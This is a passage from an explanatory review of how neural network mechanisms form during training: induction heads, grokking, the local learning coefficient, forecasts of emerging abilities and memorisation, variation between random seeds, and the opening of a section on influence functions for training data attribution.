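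Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked how induction heads formed in 34 transformers (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*). They tested each head on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of real text doesn't help. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence, and raised the logit of the token it attended to.

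They also measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to predict later text. Their score is

in-context learning score = (average loss at the 500th token) − (average loss at the 50th token).

If the loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. With the extra context, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

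Early in training, the extra context reduced the loss by less than 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the reduction grew to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of the run. Induction heads formed in the same period, which was perhaps 1–2% of training for large models. The average loss showed only a small bump. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump and never acquired much in-context learning.

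Predictions for individual words changed as one would expect if models had started to use induction. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The timing alone is weak evidence that induction heads are responsible. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints, so changes that happened at different times could easily seem to coincide. Apart from a few runs on different data, all the models saw the same tokens in the same order. The models may also have learned a general ability to combine information across layers at this point, which could have produced both induction heads and other mechanisms for using context.

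### Changing when a mechanism can form

To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In attention, each position *j* has a key, a list of numbers that other positions use to decide how much to attend to it. The modified model replaces each key with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

new *k*ⱼ = *s* · *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) · *k*ⱼ₋₁.

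Training sets a separate value of *s*, between 0 and 1, for each head. With this "smeared key", the position of C automatically carries some information about B, so a single head can find C by searching for B, without a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

One-layer models now acquire in-context learning, as they should if induction heads are its main source. Deeper models acquire it earlier, which the same hypothesis suggested might happen.

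This experiment supports a different claim from ablation. Ablation can show that a finished model depends on its induction heads for in-context learning, but not that their formation produced the ability. Another mechanism might have produced it first, with induction heads taking over later. Or a general ability to combine layers might have produced the improvement, with induction heads as only one of its results. To test the stronger claim that the heads' formation brought the ability about, a researcher has to change when or whether they can form and see whether the ability changes accordingly.

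This experiment gives weaker support to the stronger claim, because smeared keys give every head access to the preceding token, which could also help some other mechanism. Olsson and colleagues rate the experiment as medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones. They consider ablation their best evidence, but they did not ablate heads in their largest models. In small models without MLPs, ablation indicated that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

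Later work suggests that some induction heads turn into "function vector" heads as training continues, and that these become the main heads a model uses to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025, as reported by Barez and colleagues). An account of in-context learning based on early training may therefore be wrong about the finished model.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but begins to generalise only after much more training. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside a one-layer transformer during this delay.

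Nanda and colleagues trained a network to do addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around at 113 like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the test pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

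The finished network places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. To add *a* and *b*, the network performs these steps:

1. It represents the inputs by the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values, using the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and the matching one for the sine.
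3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

The network does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), called the key frequencies, and adds the results. A single frequency would not separate the candidates well. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets 0.998, but with *k* = 35 it gets −0.99, so its total is far below the correct answer's.

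Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to define two progress measures, quantities that track how a mechanism forms. **Restricted loss** is the loss when they keep only the key frequencies in the output, and it falls as the trigonometric circuit improves. **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data when they remove only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should depend little on any particular frequencies, so this loss stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as it comes to rely on the circuit. They used these measures to divide the training run into three phases.

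| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Continues to fall | Drops suddenly |

The network thus formed its general circuit well before it did well on the test. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) attributes the delay to interference from the memorised solution, which adds noise to the general circuit's output. Suppose that on a new pair, the general circuit adds 3 to the logit of the right answer while the memorised solution adds 5 to the logit of a wrong one, so the network gives the wrong answer. If the general circuit's contribution then grows steadily to 4 and the memorised solution's shrinks steadily to 3, the network switches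 to the right answer when the two cross, even though both changed gradually.

Nanda and colleagues' explanation is after the fact. They took the key frequencies from the finished network and looked for them in earlier checkpoints. Another run may produce different frequencies. They also say they cannot predict when the transition will come.

### Why the general solution replaces the memorised one

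A network that already answers every training example correctly seems to have little reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it changes because the general solution gets the same results with smaller weights. With weight decay, the quantity that training minimises is

total loss = prediction loss + (*α*/2) · ‖*θ*‖²,

where ‖*θ*‖ is the overall size of the weights and *α* sets the strength of the decay. Once the answers are correct, training can still lower the prediction loss by making the logits larger, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits from weights of the same size. Training can therefore reduce the total loss by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one.

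On this account, grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simple simulation with one lookup table for each solution. Generalisation came late only when both conditions held. When they made the general solution less efficient, the test loss stayed high, and when they made both solutions equally quick to learn, the delay disappeared.

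The account also implies that a memorising circuit should become less efficient as the dataset grows, because it has to accommodate nearly every new example. A general circuit already handles the new examples, so its efficiency should stay the same. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but networks that had learned the trigonometric algorithm did not.

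The two solutions should then be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues used this critical size to predict two phenomena that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

**Ungrokking** should occur when a network that has generalised continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size. Memorisation is then more efficient, so the network should return to it and fail the test again. Varma and colleagues also predicted that the effect would set in sharply around the critical size, and that final test accuracy would not depend on the strength of weight decay. Their experiments confirmed these predictions, and further arithmetic-like tasks gave similar results. Ungrokking differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks learn new tasks, because the researchers only removed training examples and added none.

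**Semi-grokking** should occur near the critical size, where a network might end up with a mixture of both solutions and a middling test score. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six clearly ended this way, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before generalising fully.

Ungrokking is the more convincing success because the theory predicted where it would happen and what would not affect it. The theory only allowed for semi-grokking. Each network could instead have ended up with one solution or the other, so the absence of semi-grokking would not have refuted the theory. Even so, a theory of how training selects mechanisms correctly described behaviour that the researchers had not yet seen, which is rare in this field.

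This explanation of grokking is incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that other tendencies in ordinary training have a similar effect, but they did not test this. They also point out that grokking depends on a clear gap between an inefficient solution that the network learns quickly and an efficient one that it learns slowly. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning.

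### What comes first in language models

Language models are also trained on far more data than these small networks, usually with fewer repetitions. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining. But internal changes have preceded improvements in behaviour in some language models too.

Masked language models such as BERT learn to fill in words hidden from a text. During training, some of their attention heads begin to attend from a word to grammatically related words, such as from a verb to its object. According to Barez and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that this syntactic attention structure emerged during a sharp drop in the loss, before the model's score on a grammar benchmark improved. They also found that suppressing the structure during training delayed the model's grammatical ability.

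Like the smeared-key experiment, this one intervenes on how the structure forms. Biderman and colleagues regard the result as confirmation that the structure caused the improvement in grammar. The delay is good evidence that the structure helps a model acquire grammar, though it doesn't rule out that a model could acquire it another way.

Barez and colleagues report that Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that one model's knowledge of facts stopped improving for a while, then improved rapidly. Circuits that use attention to recall facts formed during the plateau, so, as in grokking, the internals changed while the behaviour stayed flat. The order of events suggests that the circuits caused the improvement, but this is weaker evidence than the experiment on grammar, because something else that developed during the plateau could have caused it.

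Models also tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones. Biderman and colleagues cite findings that a language model's predictions first resemble the overall frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of triples. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes a similar progression in transformers trained on Markov chains, which are random sequences where each symbol depends only on the one before it. The transformers at first predicted every symbol with equal probability. They then used how often each symbol had appeared in the context, and finally switched rapidly to using which symbols tended to follow the current one. The paper found evidence that the simpler solution delayed the correct one, so an early mechanism can slow the formation of a later one even if the finished model shows no sign of it.

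Mechanisms can also change after they form. Tigges and colleagues (2024) traced circuits across checkpoints and model sizes, and Biderman and colleagues summarise the result as showing that high-level mechanisms stay stable while the neurons that take part change considerably. A statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" may therefore become false while the description of the algorithm remains correct. A feature's direction in activation space also keeps moving after the feature has acquired a clear meaning, until it settles, so a probe trained at one checkpoint can work less well at another.

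### Are the changes really abrupt?

Researchers often call the sudden appearance of an ability "emergence", whether it happens during training or as models get larger. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that reported cases were artefacts of how researchers scored the answers.

Suppose a task has a ten-token answer that counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, given that the earlier ones were right, it solves the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

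| Probability of each token | Loss per token (nats) | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 82% |

The model improves at every step, but the last column alone makes it look as if the model could hardly do the task and then suddenly learned it. In such a case, there may be no sudden internal change to explain.

This explains some reported cases but not all. Barez and colleagues cite studies from 2024 to 2026 that found sharp transitions within single training runs in continuous measures, in the losses on individual examples, and in internal representations. Induction heads and grokking are also hard to explain as artefacts of this kind, because the in-context learning score (a difference between two losses) and the test loss in grokking are both continuous, yet they change abruptly.

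Averaging can also hide real transitions. If a model suddenly learns something that lowers its loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand, the average loss falls by only 0.002 nats. Many such improvements at different times can add up to a smooth curve. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) developed a method called POLCA to find these hidden transitions. It breaks down the changes in each example's loss along the main directions in which the weights move during training, then groups examples whose losses follow similar paths. Barez and colleagues report that some of these groups corresponded to concepts that the model learned abruptly, although the average loss did not change unusually at those points.

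However, behaviour can change abruptly without an abrupt change in any component. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied how induction heads emerge in controlled settings. According to Barez and colleagues, it found that many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour and that their contributions largely added up. The sharp improvement came from their combined effect rather than from a single head switching on.

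Much of the disagreement about whether mechanisms form suddenly or gradually depends on what researchers measure. Accuracy can jump while the loss improves smoothly, the loss on a few examples can drop suddenly while the average hardly moves, and a sudden drop in loss can come from attention heads that change slowly. Continuous measures can rule out scoring as the cause of a sudden change, but Barez and colleagues still consider it an open question which transitions in behaviour reflect a real change in the underlying mechanism.

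## Can internal measurements warn of a change before behaviour shows it?

In small models, internal measurements have given advance warning of at least one change, when the models become able to continue repeated sequences. There is little evidence beyond that case. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have found nearly all their warning signs by looking back over finished training runs, as with the progress measures for grokking.

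A retrospective study can show that a signal was present before the behaviour changed, but not that someone watching the run would have known what to look for, or that the signal never appears in runs where no change follows.

### What a fair test requires

In a prospective test, researchers fix the signal, the threshold for an alarm and the predicted outcome before they see the result. They also count false alarms, which requires some runs in which the model never acquires the ability. If the model acquires it in every run, even an alarm that always sounds at step 1,000 will produce no false alarms.

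The length of the warning also matters, because a rule that triggers just as the ability appears gives nobody time to act, even if it correctly ranks runs by how early they gain the ability.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows how a signal that seems to predict a change in past runs can fail on new ones. In experiments on grokking, one internal signal seemed to warn of generalisation 34,200 training steps ahead. When Howe applied the same rule, unchanged, to new runs, it raised alarms in models that never generalised. The signal had mostly been responding to the changes Howe made to the training procedure to speed up or delay grokking. The overall size of the weights forecast grokking well in ordinary runs, but its median warning time fell to zero when Howe's interventions controlled that size directly.

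### The local learning coefficient

Researchers can use the local learning coefficient (LLC) without first understanding the mechanism, which a progress measure requires. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the measure for a particular trained solution. Suppose training has reached weights *w*\* at which the loss is at a local minimum. Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within *ε* of that minimum. As *ε* approaches zero, this volume shrinks roughly as

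*V*(*ε*) ≈ *c* · *ε*^*λ*,

where *c* is a constant and the exponent *λ* is the LLC. Some cases have an additional logarithmic factor.

Two models, each with a single weight *x*, show how this works. In both, the best value is *x* = 0, and "volume" means the length of an interval.

- **Loss *x*².** The loss is at most *ε* when *x* lies between −*ε*^(1/2) and *ε*^(1/2). The interval has length 2*ε*^(1/2), so *λ* = 1/2.
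- **Loss *x*⁴.** The loss is at most *ε* when *x* lies between −*ε*^(1/4) and *ε*^(1/4). The interval has length 2*ε*^(1/4), so *λ* = 1/4.

With *ε* = 0.0001, the first interval has length 0.02 and the second 0.2. Making *ε* 16 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 4 but the second by only a factor of 2. A lower LLC therefore means that more of the nearby settings are almost equally good, and researchers call such a solution more degenerate. *λ* can also be read as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance *ε* is halved.

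The LLC doesn't measure how steep the loss is. For the loss 100*x*², the interval is ten times shorter than for *x*², but its length still varies as *ε*^(1/2), so *λ* is still 1/2.

With several weights, the LLC acts like a count of the directions that affect the loss. If the loss rises quadratically in *d* independent directions, *λ* = *d*/2, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. For the loss (*u* + *v*)², both weights affect the loss, but a change in *u* can cancel a change in *v*. Only their sum matters, so *λ* is 1/2 instead of 1. This is why researchers treat the LLC as a measure of a model's effective complexity.

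The theory also suggests why complexity might change in stages. In Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to weight settings instead of training one set, the most probable region after *n* examples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

*n* · *L* + *λ* · log *n*,

where *L* is the region's loss. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and region B has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 50. With 10,000 examples, the values are about 5,092 for A and 5,361 for B, so the simpler region wins. With 100,000 examples, they are about 50,115 and 49,576, and the more accurate region wins. The switch comes at about 43,000 examples. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, though, so this is an analogy and does not predict when a real network will change.

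### How researchers estimate it, and what can go wrong

Nobody can calculate the volume *V*(*ε*) directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead sample weight settings near the trained ones. Their sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starts at *w*\* and takes many small steps. Each step moves the weights towards lower loss on a random batch of data, pulls them back towards *w*\*, and adds random noise. The estimate is

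*λ̂* = *nβ* · (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at *w*\*),

where *β* is usually 1/log *n*. If *n* is one million and the average loss of the samples is 0.001 higher than at *w*\*, the estimate is about 72. If most nearby settings work almost as well as the trained ones, the average loss hardly rises and the estimate is low.

The estimate depends on how researchers configure the sampler. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes three common failures. If the pull towards lower loss is too strong, the estimate can explode. If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't explore enough before it stops. If the pull back towards *w*\* is too weak, the sampler can move to a better solution, so the estimate no longer describes the original one. Settings that work at the end of training can also fail at earlier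 checkpoints.

A more basic problem with using the LLC during training is that it is defined at a local minimum, and weights in the middle of a run are usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates when the pull back was strong enough, but they regard the reason as an open question.

There is also no proof that the sampler gives the right answer in a neural network. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, show that the usual guarantees assume a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can grow, and that even simple networks with more than one layer exceed it. They therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and whose true LLC is known. The samplers recovered useful information in networks with up to about 100 million weights, and a version of SGLD that adapts its steps to each weight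 did best. The true LLC of most other networks is unknown, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to tell whether a sampler has converged.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide training into stages. They trained two transformers:

- a language model with about 3 million weights, two layers of attention and no MLPs
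- a model with about 50,000 weights that received pairs (*x*, *y*) generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict *y* for a new *x*

They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints and placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. This produced five stages for each model. They then looked for changes in each model's structure and behaviour during those stages.

| Model | Training steps | LLC | What changed |
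|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Rises | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Rises | Uses token positions and learns common phrases |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Previous-token heads form |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| Language | After 17,000 | Rises | None found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Rises | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
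| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Rises | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Falls | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights shrink to zero |
| Regression | After 320,000 | Changes little | None found |

The drops in the local learning coefficient (LLC) suggest that a model can become simpler while its loss keeps improving. Current theories of training don't explain this well.

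The match between stages and changes is encouraging because Hoogland and colleagues didn't have to specify which mechanism to track when they measured the LLC. But the LLC did not give advance warning. The researchers smoothed the whole curve before locating its plateaus, so later checkpoints influenced where they placed earlier boundaries. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for calling the curve flat. There was one early sign in the language model, where the future induction and previous-token heads began to work together in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs visibly changed. However, the researchers found this by measuring connections between heads they had already identified.

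The paper's title says that degeneracy "drives" development, but Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal connection to future work. Other random seeds gave similar stages, though they don't claim that the same stages occur in all transformers. They expect only large changes to be visible in the LLC of a whole model.

Estimating the LLC for separate parts of a model can reveal more than estimating it for the whole model. According to Barez and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for each attention head in a two-layer transformer (this is not the team that studied GPT-2's indirect-object circuit). Heads with similar roles had similar LLC curves, and comparing them led the team to a previously unknown circuit for common groups of tokens that need not be adjacent. The method takes a lot of compute, and researchers have shown it to work only on toy models.

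### A comparison with a circuit in a larger model

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether this kind of geometry agrees with a circuit found by intervention. They tested Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights and 154 saved checkpoints, on choosing the right closing bracket. The finished model chooses correctly about 60% of the time when there are four bracket types.

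Researchers first identified a circuit of 26 attention heads and MLPs without using geometry. To check it, they removed the part of the activations that was supposed to record which brackets were open. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left accuracy near 60%.

They then asked whether, across all 144 heads and MLPs, the components with the most constrained weights also have the largest effect when ablated, and whether weight constraint and ablation effect change at the same points in training.

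At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate ranked the components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. On ordinary text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. Some decline was likely because the researchers had identified the circuit on artificial strings, but this decline was large enough that the two rankings barely agreed.

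The main measure used to study changes over time was the Fisher trace, which measures how steeply the loss rises on average when a component's weights move slightly. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect. Replacing the component's own ablation effect with the median effect across the model lowered the correlation only to 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend that affected all components together.

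A measure closer to the LLC counts the directions in which a component's weights are tightly constrained. It was more specific to individual components, and it tracked changes in the ablation effect fairly well for components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those in it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes stronger along directions that are already constrained, so the count doesn't rise. This is a serious problem for using the count as a warning, because people would want to monitor the circuit.

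Redundancy was a problem here too, because eight attention heads in the first layer can partly replace one another. The sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71), but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

Ji and colleagues also found that standard SGLD settings moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained model. To avoid this, they restricted most of their measurements to weight settings that preserved the model's predictions. Earlier LLC estimates at this scale lacked this check.

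They derived four predictions from theory, including that changes in Fisher information should track changes in causal effect. But they tested them on existing checkpoints and compared changes over the same interval, so none of the results forecast a later change. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition in advance.

### A forecast made in advance

Howe did make such forecasts, using a known mechanism instead of the LLC to predict when a small transformer would learn to continue repeated sequences. The warning signal was the previous-token head, which normally forms before the induction head that depends on it.

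Howe first trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before that, or about 15% of the training steps up to that point. Models that formed the head earlier also acquired the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

To turn this into a forecast, Howe fixed a rule that the ability will arrive 825 to 1,125 steps after a first-layer head's previous-token score reaches 0.10. Howe then tested the rule on runs whose settings had played no part in choosing it. The rule was right for all ten runs of a wider model trained on less repetitive text, and for nine of ten runs on a new artificial language. It also raised no false alarms in six runs that could not acquire the ability.

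A rule based on the training loss ranked the original 30 runs just as well, though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. The rule's median warning was only 50 steps, shorter than the internal signal's in this experiment.

Howe then tried to make the rule fail. In a new language, knowing the preceding token was useful for the task itself, so previous-token heads formed even in models that could not learn to continue repetitions. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten of these runs. A revised rule that also required an early improvement in copying gave no false alarms, and its median warning was 1,900 steps in the runs that did acquire the ability. This is a good repair, but the revised rule relies partly on behaviour and no longer on internals alone.

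The fixed delay also failed under different training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times longer. Howe found that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the step where the ability appeared, and replaced the fixed delay with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. After an alarm at step 5,000, for example, the ability should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. This rule was right in all five runs at another learning rate, though a range this wide is easier to hit.

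The experiment meets most of the requirements for a fair test, but it is reported in one single-author preprint and covers one ability in very small models. Howe also registered the predictions in a personal code repository instead of with a third party. Larger models provide some support. In OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, a checkpoint after one billion tokens contained a previous-token head but showed no ability to continue repetitions. The ability was present at the next checkpoint Howe examined, after 21 billion tokens. This confirms the order but gives only a very rough idea of the delay.

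### Forecasts that use little internal evidence

Internal signals are worth measuring only if they improve on simpler forecasts. According to Howe, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses the batch size, the context length and simple statistics of the training text to predict when induction heads form. The prediction is the same for every random seed. In Howe's 30 runs, a constant forecast of step 6,525 would have been wrong by at most 875 steps, or about 13%. The internal signal reduced this uncertainty, but a developer who knew the constant would have had a reasonable estimate before training began.

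Researchers have stated the forecasting problem most clearly for **memorisation**. A language model sometimes learns a training sequence well enough to reproduce it word for word, which is a concern if the sequence contains private information. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) tests whether fully trained smaller models, or early checkpoints of a large model, can be used to predict which specific sequences the large model will have memorised by the end of training.

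Barez and colleagues explain why a forecast of which sequences a large model will memorise should prioritise recall, the share of memorised sequences that it catches. If the model will memorise 100 sensitive sequences and the forecast flags 60 of them, recall is 0.6 and the developer will train a model that can leak the other 40. A false alarm only leads to an unnecessary trial run, which uses little compute.

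Much smaller models were not viable predictors, and neither were early checkpoints once the researchers accounted for the compute they required. The researchers did derive a scaling law for choosing the best predictor with a fixed amount of compute.

Part of the difficulty may be that memorisation changes during training. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* cites evidence that models absorb sequences most readily about 10–20% of the way through, and that they gradually forget earlier data unless they see it again. A forecast therefore has to account for how well the model handles language at that point, its spare capacity, and the other data competing for that capacity. An early checkpoint gives little information about what later data will displace.

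Internal measurements might give early warning of a change, but the evidence is limited. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tries to predict memorisation in Pythia from measurements at a single checkpoint, such as how closely the weight change that training on a sequence would produce matches the update the model actually received. The researchers fit their predictor to sequences from a finished run, so this is again a retrospective test. Forecasting seems easier for models fine-tuned to classify text. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) reports accurate predictions after 20–40% of one pass through the data. Measuring memorisation directly required training 100 comparison models, and the forecast took about 150 times less computation.

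**Emergence laws** forecast whether a larger model will have an ability that smaller ones lack. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, rely on the observation that fine-tuning brings out an ability in models that are otherwise too weak to show it. Their method has four steps:

1. Take several small models and fine-tune copies of each on different amounts of data for the task.
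2. For each amount of data, plot task performance against the model's pretraining loss. Performance stays flat among weak models and starts to rise once the loss is low enough.
3. Fit a curve to how this starting point moves as the amount of fine-tuning data changes.
4. Extend the curve to almost no fine-tuning data. The result is the pretraining loss at which a model should begin to show the ability from a few examples in its prompt.

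For example, suppose performance starts to rise at a loss of 2.6 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 2.5 with 1,000 and at 2.4 with 100. The trend suggests that a model given only a handful of examples will need a loss below 2.4 before its performance starts to rise. A developer can then use an ordinary scaling law to estimate how large a model must be to reach that loss.

Barez and colleagues report that this method predicted whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. The method changes the weights of small models and can be used without understanding their mechanisms, but someone has to name the ability in advance and collect data for it.

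An emergence law estimates how capable a model must be before an ability appears, while an internal precursor can indicate that the ability is about to appear in a particular run. A developer could use the law to plan a run and the precursor to decide when to test more often. Researchers have not yet shown that adding internal measurements makes an emergence law more accurate or extends its range.

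### How much training runs differ

All these forecasts assume that one training run is a reasonable guide to another. Two runs with the same model design and data can still differ if they use different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

*PolyPythias* (2025) trained 45 new versions of Pythia models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs generally developed in very similar ways, but a few were clear outliers. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Chang and colleagues (2024), who followed a million tokens of text through five training runs and found that sudden changes in the loss on particular tokens also occurred at similar points across runs.

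*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differed between models trained from different seeds. After a short initial phase, the models quickly became more alike, then moved sharply apart. All but the smaller models then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. The models also agreed more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones.

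If researchers compare seeds during the early convergence, they may therefore underestimate how much the runs are about to diverge. They may also overestimate the variation among large models if they extrapolate from small ones, at least for next-token predictions.

Averages can hide larger differences between seeds in specific abilities. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations, using a learning score from 0 to 1. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of cases it was at least 0.16.

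*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of training models on artificial symbol sequences before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the benefit on a broad set of tasks was stable, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 percentage points. The effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so someone who ran only one seed could have predicted either a small harm or a small benefit.

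A forecast from one run should therefore come with a range, and researchers need other runs to estimate that range. Howe used 15 of the 30 original runs to measure how far the forecasts missed, then chose an interval wide enough to cover about 90% of new runs. The interval covered all 15 remaining runs. This method works only if the new run resembles the old ones, and a few runs may not reveal the outliers. If one run in ten were an outlier, a sample of three runs would contain no outliers about 73% of the time.

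Developers of the largest models usually have only one run at full scale, and no matching run in which the ability was blocked. Howe suggests building smaller models that cannot acquire a given ability, either because the training data lack what it requires or because the architecture rules it out. Developers could use these models to measure false alarms, but they would still have to assume that an alarm calibrated on small models works the same way in a large one.

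## Which training data caused a behaviour?

A training example contributed to a behaviour if the model would have behaved differently without the example, or with more weight on it. Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate that difference. It starts from a behaviour the model already has, unlike forecasts of emerging abilities, which are made while the model is still training.

The most direct way to test whether a training example caused a behaviour is to remove it, retrain the model with the same settings, and compare the two models. But testing each of 400,000 examples this way takes 400,000 training runs, and several times as many to separate the effect of each example from that of the random seed. For a large language model, even one extra pretraining run is usually too expensive. Removing examples one at a time can also be misleading. If two documents contain the same fact,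 removing only one may not change the model's behaviour, just as ablating one of two redundant attention heads can have no effect.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the result of retraining from the finished model alone. Suppose the weights *θ*\* minimise the average loss over *n* training examples. Now give one example *z* slightly more weight, so that training minimises

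average loss + *ε* · *ℓ*(*z*, *θ*),

where *ℓ*(*z*, *θ*) is the loss on *z* and *ε* is a small number. The best weights shift a little, and two quantities determine the shift. The **gradient** ∇*ℓ*(*z*, *θ*\*) lists how steeply the loss on *z* changes with each weight, which gives the direction in which *z* pulls. The **Hessian** *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply that loss curves, and so how strongly the data as a whole resist the pull. The weights shift at the rate

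d*θ*\*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*z*, *θ*\*).

To get the effect on a behaviour, researchers choose a measure *M* of it, such as the loss on a test answer, and multiply by its gradient:

influence of *z* on *M* = −∇*M*(*θ*\*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*z*, *θ*\*).

Removing an example corresponds to *ε* = −1/*n*, so the predicted change in *M* is −1/*n* times the influence.

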